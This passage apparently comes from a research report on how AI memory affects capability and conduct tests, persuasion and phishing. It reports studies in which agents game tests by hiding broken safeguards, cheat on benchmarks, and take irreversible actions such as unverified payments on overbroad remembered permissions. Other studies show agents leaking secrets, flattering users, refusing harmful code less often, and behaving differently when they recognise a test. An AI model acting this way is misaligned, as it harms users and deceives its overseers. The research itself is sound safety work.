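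METR has also studied people who know their projects well. In a trial in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. METR called the result surprising in a summary that the software developer Willison quotes in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

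A natural explanation is that the developers knew a lot about their projects that wasn't written down. An AI tool might suggest code that worked but broke an unwritten rule, and the developer would then have to find and fix the problem. The trial didn't test this, because METR varied only whether people could use AI. A test would have needed to compare the same tool with and without detailed project notes, or the same developers on familiar and unfamiliar projects.

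The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for pay, so some of those who benefited most stayed out of the study. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people further. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

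METR didn't compare tools with and without stored knowledge, so the change from slower to faster could have several causes. The tools may have learned the unwritten rules, since agents such as Claude Code, which can search a project's files and load saved instructions, became much more common during 2025. But the models had also improved, and the developers had gained more practice with AI.

Comparing the two groups in the follow-up provides a weak test of whether missing project knowledge was the main obstacle. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones, which probably have fewer unwritten rules. If those rules were the main obstacle, AI should have helped the new group more. The estimates suggest it helped them less, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance.

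### Separating stored knowledge from computation and practice

The studies differ in which of the three effects they varied and which they left combined. Anthropic's RNA design test, which gave models reports from earlier attempts, belongs in the comparison because RNA design is close to a dangerous field.

| Evidence | Computation | Human learning | Stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber runs | Varied on purpose | None during a run | Summaries within one run |
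| Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial | Chosen by each participant | Eight weeks in both groups | Not stated |
| Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study | Chosen by each participant | Possible in both conditions | Unclear |
| METR's time horizons | Limited for each run | None for the agent | None between runs |
| METR's developer trials | Chosen by each developer | Project experience and practice with AI | Not varied separately |
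| Anthropic's RNA design test | Increased along with the reports | None | Eight scored reports |

Some researchers have built cyber agents that revise their own prompts, tools or workflow after failing at a practice target, then try again. These revisions carry knowledge from one attempt to the next and can raise success rates. But that knowledge mostly concerns the target the agent is already attacking, so these experiments don't show how much knowledge built up over months of other work would help against a new target.

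McFadyen and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of computation from that of a record of earlier work, though not in a dangerous field. Using runs on five benchmarks in software, maths, medicine and general knowledge, they compared one long run, in which an agent built on its own history, with ten shorter runs that each started fresh. Both approaches had the same total budget, and the ten runs counted as a success if any of them solved the task.

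With the largest budgets, ten fresh runs did better on average on all five benchmarks. The success rate rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, and from 65.7% to 72.0% on TerminalBench, which tests command-line work. An agent's own history can evidently hurt its performance, perhaps by keeping it on a bad approach that it would abandon if it started fresh.

But one long run did better at smaller budgets, because each of the ten short runs had too few tokens to get far. Newer models also gained less from fresh starts. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, the three newest of the six models did better with one long run. This is weak evidence, with only 12 problems, but it fits the idea that models are getting better at using their own history.

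The two arrangements had the same budget but didn't always use the same amount of computation, because software stopped a run when the model kept submitting much the same answer. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, this ended at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs before they had used all their tokens. Some of the advantage of ten fresh runs could therefore come from using more computation.

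A product with memory differs from both arrangements because it starts fresh each time but keeps selected lessons from earlier runs. To measure what those lessons add, researchers would need to compare ten runs that share notes with ten that don't, giving both groups the same amount of computation.

Such an experiment would be affordable in cybersecurity. Running each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks five times with notes and five times without would take 710 runs. At AISI's average of about $10 a run, this would cost roughly $7,100, plus the cost of building up the notes.

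A laboratory trial would be much harder. Suppose 70% of novices could grow cells using a chatbot without memory, and 80% using one with memory. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a standard two-sided test, researchers would need about 290 people in each group. Hong and colleagues gave 77 people access to models, and each could spend up to 156 hours in the laboratory.

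## What personal information adds to persuasion and fraud

A laboratory trial large enough to isolate the effect of memory would be slow and expensive, but a persuasion trial can take a few minutes per person. Researchers can give a model facts about someone or withhold them, keep everything else the same, and then ask that person what they think. In political conversations, the facts seem to make the model little more persuasive. They may help more in phishing, where a fraudulent message tries to get someone to open a link or hand over information, but the evidence there is weaker.

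### Debates with and without a profile

In the best-known trial, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 people for short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers then randomly assigned them to argue one side against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half the conditions, the opponent could see these six facts, and the researchers told GPT-4 to use them to make its arguments more convincing.

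Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The main outcome was the odds of ending up closer to the opponent's side. The table compares each condition with debates between two people who had no information about each other.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with the six facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
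| GPT-4 with them | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The headline result of 81.2% compares a model that has personal data with a person who doesn't, so it combines the effect of the model with the effect of the data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data shows what the data added. Dividing the odds ratio with the data (1.812) by the one without it (1.219) gives about 1.49, so the six facts raised the odds by about 49%.

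Because of a calculation error, the original paper reported a p-value of 0.04 and called this difference statistically significant. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), published in September, gives a p-value of 0.07 and an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The researchers now say this comparison alone can't establish that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive.

If the odds ratio is r, the more persuasive condition has the larger effect in r/(1 + r) of the cases where the two conditions' effects differ. For the two versions of GPT-4, this is about 60%, with an interval from 49% to 69%. Only 150 people debated each version, too few to tell whether the personal facts did nothing or helped a lot.

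Salvi and colleagues also measured features of GPT-4's writing, such as analytical language, emotional tone and length, and found very similar distributions with and without personal information. GPT-4 may still have picked different arguments for different people, which these measures could easily miss.

### A trial with 77,000 people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had enough participants to detect much smaller effects. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

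They tried three ways of using personal data:

- They put the participant's initial rating, and the participant's own explanation of it, into the model's prompt.
- They fine-tuned models on earlier conversations together with participants' views, explanations and nine demographic and political facts.
- They trained a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive each possible reply will be, to use all of this information when it picked the best reply.

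On average, these methods added 0.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. The other changes that the researchers tested did much more:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Personal data, all methods combined | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.59 |
| A prompt to argue with facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
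| A reward model without personal data, on open-weight models | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, compared with an older one of the same size | 3.50 |

The average combination of model, prompt and training moved people by 9.4 points, so personal data raised the effect by about a twentieth. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination would move people by 15.9 points. Better elicitation therefore matters far more than a user profile for this kind of persuasion. A company that tested with an average set-up would miss about 6.5 points, some fifteen times what personal data added.

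The models seem to have persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. When the researchers told models to use facts and evidence, the models made more checkable claims and changed people's views more, though the most persuasive models also made more false claims. Knowing who the person was may have helped so little because most facts about the NHS or housing costs are equally useful for persuading anyone who holds the opposite view.

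### Why the two trials seem to disagree

The two results are compatible. Suppose people's answers on the 100-point scale vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, after allowing for their initial views. With 150 people per group, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6.5 points. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.43 points, it would need about 34,000 people per group. The debate trial was too small to detect an effect the size of the one in the larger trial, and its wide interval doesn't exclude one.

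Personal data may also have been more useful in the debates than in the larger trial. Salvi's team limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for evidence and made the choice of argument more important. Models in the larger trial had up to ten turns and could learn about the participant from the replies, which probably made a profile less valuable.

The larger trial is harder to criticize for using the wrong facts, because a person's own explanation of why they oppose a policy seems more useful to a persuader than their age or education. But the strongest models in the trial were those available in May 2025, and newer ones may be better at using information about a person to build an argument.

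Trials of single messages have produced mixed results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports studies with 1,788 people in total, in which messages that ChatGPT tailored to a reader's psychological profile had more influence than untailored messages. However, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which reviews this research, cites large studies in which tailoring added little to a strong generic prompt. A profile may help most when the generic message is poor.

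*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies.

Persuasion can still be a serious risk, even though it doesn't seem to depend much on a profile of the user. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and reports that AI was more persuasive than the experts.

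### Phishing emails

Personal details could matter more in phishing than in political persuasion, because a phishing email has to look like something the recipient might really receive, while a political argument can be convincing whoever sends it.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 180 working adults in the US. Participants described their jobs, and GPT-4o wrote each of them eight simulated phishing emails using four levels of detail. The participants knew the emails were fake. They rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

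| What the model knew | Average rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker's name and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The clearest difference was between the lowest and highest levels of detail. At the highest level, ratings were 7.6 points higher (95% interval 4.1 to 11.1), and the odds that someone would open the link were 2.29 times as high (1.52 to 3.43). A name and job title alone made no clear difference. Among people who didn't choose to open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% to 28% with more detail.

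These percentages reflect what people said they would do in a survey that announced its purpose, so they don't show how many people would click at work. Participants might have been more careful than usual because they were looking for fraud, or less careful because nothing was at stake. The comparison between levels is more informative than the percentages, since the same people judged emails at every level in the same conditions.

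The details helped only when they fitted the person's job. About a third of participants' comments on personalisation were negative, mostly because a detail was wrong or vague. One person rejected an email because it mentioned lesson plans, which they don't write. Since participants had supplied the facts themselves, many of these mistakes probably came from the model adding details it hadn't been given.

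The available field evidence doesn't isolate the effect of personal data well. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on 101 people who had signed up for a study without being told that it was about phishing. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary scam email, 54% for emails that an AI system wrote after researching each recipient online, and 56% when a person also helped.

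The research may not explain all of this jump, because the emails also differed in subject and writing quality. Human experts also achieved 54%, using the same email for everyone in their group. It included the recipient's name and suited students and researchers in general, but contained none of the individual detail that the AI system had collected. With about 25 people in each group, the true difference between the experts' results and the AI system's could be nearly 28 percentage points in either direction.

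The more certain advantage of AI is that it makes personalized messages cheaper to produce. An expert can write one email that suits 25 people at a university, but doesn't have time to write a different one for each of thousands of people. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when there are many targets. The AI system found accurate and useful information on 88% of the participants, so much of what an attacker wants may already be public.

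Stored personal context matters most when an attacker needs one particular person, and less when the attacker can try many people. If the survey's percentages held in practice, a single employee would open the link 32% of the time when the sender knew only the workplace and 43% of the time when the sender had full details. If the attacker tried ten employees who each decided independently, the chance that at least one would open it would rise only from about 98% to more than 99%.

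An attacker outside a company may have to guess who is working on what. An AI agent that handles the company's email and projects would already have the coworkers' names and shared work that made the difference in the survey, and these details would usually be correct. If someone misused such an agent, a test that gave the model only the company's name would probably understate how convincing the agent's messages could be.

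### From a few facts to months of conversation

The trials gave models a few facts that were accurate, recent and easy to find in the prompt. A product that remembers its users has far more information about them, but the information is of a different kind and much less tidy.

In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied ten people's conversations with an AI companion, a chatbot that people return to for company. The conversations contained 27,218 messages over periods of up to 120 days. People talked about their families, health and worries, and almost never mentioned the demographic facts that GPT-4 received in the debates. These personal details may be more useful to a persuader than demographics. The paper cites a separate measurement in which demographics explained only 1.5% of the variation in how people respond.

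A longer history could also show what persuades a particular person. *MERIT* (2026) describes an insurance-selling agent that keeps such a record. After each conversation with a persona (a profile that stands in for a customer), the agent stores a summary, an estimate of how close the persona is to committing, how well each persuasion strategy worked and what each side conceded. It uses these records in later years. None of the persuasion trials gave a model a similar record. Such a record might show that someone gave in last time after hearing about a neighbour's flood, which their age and voting preference would not reveal.

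Memory might also lead people to reveal more. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) followed people through repeated conversations with an AI agent. Its results fit the idea that when people feel remembered, they disclose more in the next session. But people felt remembered partly because they already enjoyed the conversations, so cause and effect are hard to separate. When the memory failed, one participant stopped trying to build a relationship and used the agent for speaking practice instead.

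A system that has a user's history may not be able to use it. ANCHOR, a July 2026 study of AI companions, covered 2,008 conversations with 27 personas and compared three memory setups. Behnam and colleagues report that the systems' recall of the user's state was close to chance with all three. The conversations were generated rather than real, and recalling how someone felt is a different task from persuading them. Still, a companion that can't tell whether a user was anxious or content last week will struggle to exploit that mood.

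The ten real histories support the same conclusion. Only 3.4% of people's messages depended on something outside the current thread, and when one did, the relevant message was typically about 2,000 messages back. A search of the most recent messages almost never found it. Systems were also barely better than chance at detecting when earlier messages mattered. When the researchers labelled old messages as "memories", models brought up the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often, even when nothing in it was relevant.

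The systems also assumed things about people that they had never revealed. This could make a persuader less effective than having no personal information, since donation appeals and phishing emails did badly when they were wrongly tailored.

These results are about systems that have to find relevant old messages without being told what to look for. Someone who wants to manipulate a user can tell the system to search for specific things, such as money troubles or a recent bereavement, which is easier than understanding a person in general. Poor recall in today's companions therefore limits accidental manipulation more than deliberate misuse.

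No published trial seems to have measured persuasion with and without months of real user history. The closest design is in *MemUse* (2026), where 40 people talked daily with an AI diary companion from November 2025 to February 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each session one of seven memory set-ups, ranging from a summary of earlier conversations to that summary plus much more history. But they measured participants' satisfaction and didn't try to change anyone's mind.

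Switching memory on and off between sessions would work less well for studying persuasion, because the effects last. In the large political trial, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later, so people would bring opinions formed in sessions with memory into later sessions without it. Researchers would have to assign each person to one condition for the whole study. If months of history added 5 points, and answers varied by 20 points as before, they would need about 250 people per group.

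If persuasion lasts, the effects of repeated conversations could add up, which a test of a single conversation can't measure. If a system talks to someone once a month, each conversation moves them 10 points, and 40% of the total shift survives until the next one, the shift after each conversation would grow from 10 points to 14, then 15.6, and level off at 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 16.7. A system without memory could do this too if the person kept coming back, but it would probably repeat itself. Memory would let it bring new arguments and answer last month's objections. The calculation is generous, since people may well get bored or annoyed, but it still suggests that repeated contact could matter much more than a profile.

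### Persuasion in company thresholds

Companies disagree about whether persuasion should trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI removed it from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and now addresses it through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Anthropic has no threshold for persuasion either, so neither company's threshold tests can measure what personal data adds to persuasion.

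By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The definition refers to change over the course of a person's interactions with the model, so one short conversation with a user the model has no information about would test this poorly if the product keeps information about users between conversations.

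Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must also assess the risk of harmful manipulation, and the Code explicitly mentions personalised targeting. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it still has to consider this risk even though its own framework no longer tracks it. The Code also requires tests to match the expected context of use. Together, these provisions are a fairly strong reason to include realistic user data in a manipulation test. On current evidence, though, adding a short profile would change the result much less than improving the prompt would.

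Fraud is easier to overlook, because cyber tests can omit it even though it can be one step in a cyberattack. In AISI's practice networks, for example, the agent starts with access, so it never has to trick an employee into letting it in. Those tests leave out the part of an attack where knowing people's names and projects would help most. An assistant's knowledge of the staff could help a model get into a network it couldn't otherwise enter but could move through well once inside.

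## How memory changes conduct, refusals and recognition of tests

An assistant that could trick an employee into handing over a password may still refuse to do it. A system's risk therefore depends on what it tends to do as well as what it can do, which is why Anthropic relied on alignment tests when it judged the risk from Mythos 5 acting on its own. If stored notes change a model's behaviour, conduct tests run with an empty memory store have the same weakness as capability tests run that way. In most experiments so far, memory made conduct worse, sometimes drastically. But researchers usually chose tasks that would bring out the problem, so their figures don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

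### Measuring conduct as memory grows

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows why counting an agent's mistakes over months can be a misleading way to study the effects of memory. The researchers ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations such as leaking private information piled up as the agent's memory grew. But a running total can only rise, and violations also piled up for an agent with no memory, because the emails became more frequent and more sensitive as the company neared collapse.

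Their protocol keeps the test requests the same and changes only the memory:

1. Reset the agent and give it the first ℓ interactions from a stream of ordinary office work, storing whatever its memory system normally stores.
2. Freeze the store, so that the test can't add anything to it.
3. Give the agent a fixed set of 40 requests, called probes.
4. Run each probe again with the same model and settings but no memory.
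5. Count a violation as memory-induced if the response with memory is unsafe, the response without memory is safe, and the unsafe content matches something the agent retrieved.
6. Repeat with ℓ larger by 200.

The violation rate at ℓ is the share of the 40 probes that meet the condition in step 5. Al-Tawaha and colleagues measured this rate for eight memory designs. They used the Enron emails and two invented streams of about 4,000 messages each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar's office.

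| Stream | Memory design | Violation rate as ℓ grew |
|---|---|---|
| Medical practice and registrar | Searches widely through old messages or summaries | Rose to about 30–50% |
| Medical practice and registrar | Keeps mainly recent messages | Stayed flat, often at 10–20% |
| Enron | All designs | Lower, at about 5–15%, with the same upward trend |

In one example, an employee asked what severance payment to expect. The agent's memory held a summary of two colleagues' payments, which gave a range of £15,000 to £25,000, and the agent promised the employee £20,000. Memory designs that often retrieved summaries tended to have more violations than those that retrieved the original text, because a summary can merge facts from separate cases. When the researchers shuffled the messages, violation rates mostly still rose, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order.

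These rates are probably too high. The researchers chose probes on which at least one memory design had failed in a pilot, although a random sample showed the same trend at lower rates. They also used a language model to judge the responses, and a human annotator agreed with only 81 of the 161 cases it labelled as memory-induced violations. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors don't depend on how much the agent has stored, so they can't explain the trend. This is plausible but not certain, because one common error was to count returning a person's own data to them as a leak, and an agent that has stored more may return such data more often.

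Their experiment on coding agents avoids this problem. It used two platforms on which agents can read files and run commands. The researchers planted passwords and keys with unique values, so a simple text search could find any leak. Before each of 20 probes, they filled the agent's memory with up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated notes. Leaks became more common as memory grew in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. GPT-5.4's leak rate reached 10% (2 of 20 probes) on one platform and 30% (6 of 20) on the other. No agent flagged the problem. OpenAI's dots showed a similar pattern as they worked through more tasks.

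### Harmless requests that become standing rules

Memory can also carry an instruction into a situation where it no longer fits. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied this in five Claude models and GPT-5.6. In one experiment, a user asks an agent to do a small chore, such as deleting old benchmark results. When the agent asks for confirmation, the user tells it to go ahead without checking, and the agent writes a note for future sessions. The researchers then start a new session with a high-stakes task and give the agent either this note, the raw transcript of the chore, or no memory.

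One note by Sonnet 4.6 began, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In a later session, a user asked the agent to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The agent applied it without comment in all 10 runs that included the note. In the 10 runs without the note, it raised the account with the user instead.

The table shows how often the Claude models took an irreversible action without asking, averaged over 200 such scenarios from coding and everyday life.

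| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

The chores all involved coding, but the notes did about as much damage in everyday scenarios, such as cancelling a care visit. The notes also made agents skip safety checks they could have run without bothering anyone.

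An agent can overgeneralise when it writes a memory or when it reads one. Liang and colleagues write sc(H) for the situations in which the original exchange justifies a shortcut, and sc(m) for those that the wording of the memory covers. If the agent takes the shortcut in a situation that is outside sc(H) but inside sc(m), it is following a memory that was written too broadly. Otherwise, a shortcut taken outside sc(H) means that the agent applied the memory beyond its wording.

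A user's permission can be overgeneralised both when a memory note is written and when the agent reads its memory. A judge model rated 599 notes on a five-level scale, from permission for one action to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. It rated 93% of them broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average. Raw transcripts can also make the agent less careful, and because they record exactly what the user said, the agent must be overgeneralising as it reads them. Notes rated fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. A person who checks a memory file therefore can't safely predict the agent's behaviour from the text alone.

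The old note that led Anthropic's model to name a human as the author of its code looks like a real example of the same problem.

### Flattery, harsh criticism and cheating

Notes about a user's feelings can distort later judgments of their work. In another Memory Trap experiment, users described a painful event and asked for kindness. In later sessions, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one in 55% of pairs, up from 21%, and missed 29% of errors in the user's maths, up from 22%. This is sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy. When users had instead complained about feedback that let errors through, the models became too critical. Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

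*What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) examined cases in which a stored claim contradicts evidence in the current request. DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed the stored claim in 91.7% of 300 cases. Without memory the rate was zero, as expected when there is no stored claim to follow. Filtering memories before they reached the model lowered the rate only to between 82% and 85%. Across four kinds of task, two filters reduced failures by 6.7 and 8.8 percentage points overall, but they also made the model more likely to ignore preferences it should have used.

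A sycophantic assistant might be less useful to someone developing a weapon, since it would miss more of their mistakes. Changes in conduct can therefore reduce uplift as well as weaken safeguards.

Cheating bears more directly on whether people can trust an agent with security work. Liang and colleagues had agents repair outdated software tests. The code was correct and the agent couldn't edit it, so the right response was to change the test. After ten of these sessions, the agents' notes often described changing the test as a general procedure. The researchers then set up 50 cases in which the test was correct and a safeguard was broken. In one, a permission check gave administrator rights to any unknown role. The five Claude models hid this defect by altering the test in 33 of 60 runs with notes, and in none of 15 without memory.

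The researchers also used ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the stated requirements, so an agent can only pass by cheating.

| Model | Hid a broken safeguard, without and with notes | Rise in ImpossibleBench cheating with notes | Cheating in finished runs, without and with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0%, 78.0% | 4 points | 60%, 60% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.2%, 82.3% | 16 points | 30%, 49% |
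| Opus 4.7 | 12.0%, 76.8% | 19 points | 88%, 95% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.0%, 41.2% | 45 points | 60%, 95% |
| Fable 5 | 0%, 5.3% | 1 point | 22%, 34% |

Liang and colleagues emphasise that the stronger Sonnet and Opus models cheated more with memory. The last column makes this less clear, because the overall figures count a run as honest if it reached the 300-message limit, and memory changed how often that happened. Much of Opus 4.7's increase seems to come from finishing more runs. Fable 5, the strongest model, cheated about as often overall with memory as without it, but noticeably more in the runs it finished.

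The rates also depend heavily on which notes an agent happened to write, because each model had only six sequences of practice sessions. Opus 4.8 hid 8% of the defects after five sessions, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen. The last five sessions probably didn't make it that much safer.

### Fewer refusals after useful experience

If testers estimate a model's capabilities using a version that doesn't refuse, a drop in refusals wouldn't change their estimate. It would still make the released product more dangerous, because refusals are one of its safeguards.

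*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean an agent becoming less safe as it improves itself. The researchers had a coding agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary software tasks and save the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write harmful code. Without the saved strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of requests and the attack succeeded on 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4%, the attack succeeded on 20.6%, and the remaining 25% ended in neither a refusal nor a successful attack.

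An instruction to treat memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%, still far below its original level. The experiment compared using the saved strategies only with having no memory, so it can't show whether the strategies themselves reduced refusals or whether any long prompt of coding advice would have done the same.

Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer service agent over 100 rounds and tested it every ten. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety collapsed, so a company that tested it at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Shortly before round 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This was one simulation with ten test questions, so round 60 has no special significance.

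The researchers then wrote 40 histories in which a poor shortcut had earned good feedback. Across seven models, the agents took the shortcut in an average of 71.8% of cases with these histories and in none without memory. In one medical case, a person had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on a larger set of misleading memories. Each memory store mixed correct entries with others, such as a story about coffee curing a headache, that left out an important warning. The benchmark has 108 questions on subjects such as health and finance, and 83 tasks that involve tools. The researchers also ran the questions without memory for three of the models. The table gives the share of unsafe answers in the first of three rounds.

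| Model | No memory | Mixed memory | Mixed memory, with a correction tool and web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 50.5% | 85.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 42.6% | 84.2% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.3% | 67.0% | 19.0% |

Unsafe responses increased more when simulated users praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers. With this feedback, the average share of unsafe responses across all nine models and both kinds of task rose from about 75% in the first round to 88% in the third. Without it, the share rose from about 76% to 80%. Xie and colleagues wrote the memories to mislead, so their results show how poorly models handle bad memories, but not how often an ordinary memory store would contain them.

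### When memory leaves conduct unchanged or improves it

On MemEvoBench's tool tasks, a basic memory store barely changed how often the two models tested with and without it behaved unsafely. Qwen3-32B behaved unsafely in 78.3% of first-round tasks without memory and 77.1% with it. With A-MEM, a more structured memory system, the rate fell to 60.2%. Qwen3-Next-80B's rate fell by a similar amount, from 77.1% to 59.0%.

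A-MEM isn't safer in general, though. On the benchmark's questions, Qwen3-32B gave unsafe answers 91.7% of the time with A-MEM, compared with 50.5% without memory. On the tool tasks, the models were already so unsafe without memory that they had limited room to get worse.

The form of the memory also mattered in the experiments on broken safeguards. Raw transcripts of the ten repair sessions made Sonnet 4.6 much more likely to hide a defect, but the other four models hid no more defects with transcripts than without memory. Sonnet 5 hid 0.8% of defects with transcripts, 3.2% without memory and 82.3% with its own notes. It evidently drew a harmful lesson from the sessions only when it had to summarise them.

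When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given misleading memories but could correct them and search the web, it did better on MemEvoBench's questions than it did with no memories. Web search may explain most of the difference, because the model didn't have it when tested without memory.

### Whether memory helps a model recognise a test

A conduct test is only informative if the model would behave the same way outside it. In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied whether models behave more safely when they recognise a test. They gave 17 open-weight models requests for harmful content and used another model to check the written reasoning for signs that the models recognised the test. In the conditions below, the prompt included background on AI safety tests and encouraged the model to consider whether it was in one. The figures are averages over the 17 models on one of the paper's two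 benchmarks.

| What the memory held | Recognised the test | Responded safely |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11% | 28% |
| Five ordinary conversations | 13% | 28% |
| Records of the five latest test questions | 30% | 45% |

Fan and colleagues' own summary gives a slightly smaller increase in recognition, to 2.3 times the rate without memory. The effect varied greatly between models. With test records, Mistral Large went from recognising the test 13% of the time to 97%, and its safe responses rose from 6% to 92%. DeepSeek-R1 recognised the test 92% of the time but responded safely only 7% of the time.

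Recognizing the test may not be the main reason for the safer answers. The stored records came from the model's own recent performance on the test, so a model that had just refused several harmful requests might have continued to refuse. When the researchers kept the records but added a false statement that no test was taking place, Mistral Large's recognition rate fell from 97% to 6%, yet the model still responded safely 72% of the time, which supports this explanation.

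Testers who let records of a test build up in memory can make a model look safer than it is. Fan and colleagues didn't study dangerous capabilities. A model that recognised a capability test could in principle deliberately underperform, but their experiment provides no evidence that stored records cause this.

Ordinary memory seems less of a problem, since on average it left both conduct and recognition of the test about the same. Testers therefore can't assume that a realistic memory store will hide the test. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the effect tended to be larger in bigger ones, so newer models may respond differently.

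### How learning after release could change a system's goals

A system that keeps learning could eventually pursue different goals from those it had when its developer tested it. If the weights stay fixed, any such change has to come through the memory store or the current context. Deleting the store would remove the part that came from it, but someone would have to notice the change first.

The best-supported way for memory to change an agent's conduct starts with a passing request. In another Memory Trap experiment, users told an agent to prioritise speed on one small chore. A judge model classified between 77% and 99% of each Claude model's notes as recording a lasting goal, and only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to that chore. With these notes, Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check in 51% to 72% of high-stakes scenarios, compared with less than 1% without memory. The agent gave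 too much weight to something the user had asked for, which is still far from developing ambitions of its own.

There is some evidence that remembered feedback can also change an agent's conduct. The customer service agent learned to give refunds because a refund had earned a good rating, and this began to replace its original purpose of serving the customer and the company fairly. The evidence so far comes from simulated users, whose ratings may be more consistently misguided than those of real customers.

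A growing memory store might also make the model follow the developer's instructions less closely, without giving it a new goal. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that routine notes draw the model's attention away from safety instructions and make handling passwords look normal. Their results fit this explanation, but they didn't test it against others, such as a general decline in performance with longer prompts.

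A model can also write instructions for itself. According to *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that some models had done this during training, in summaries meant for their own later contexts.

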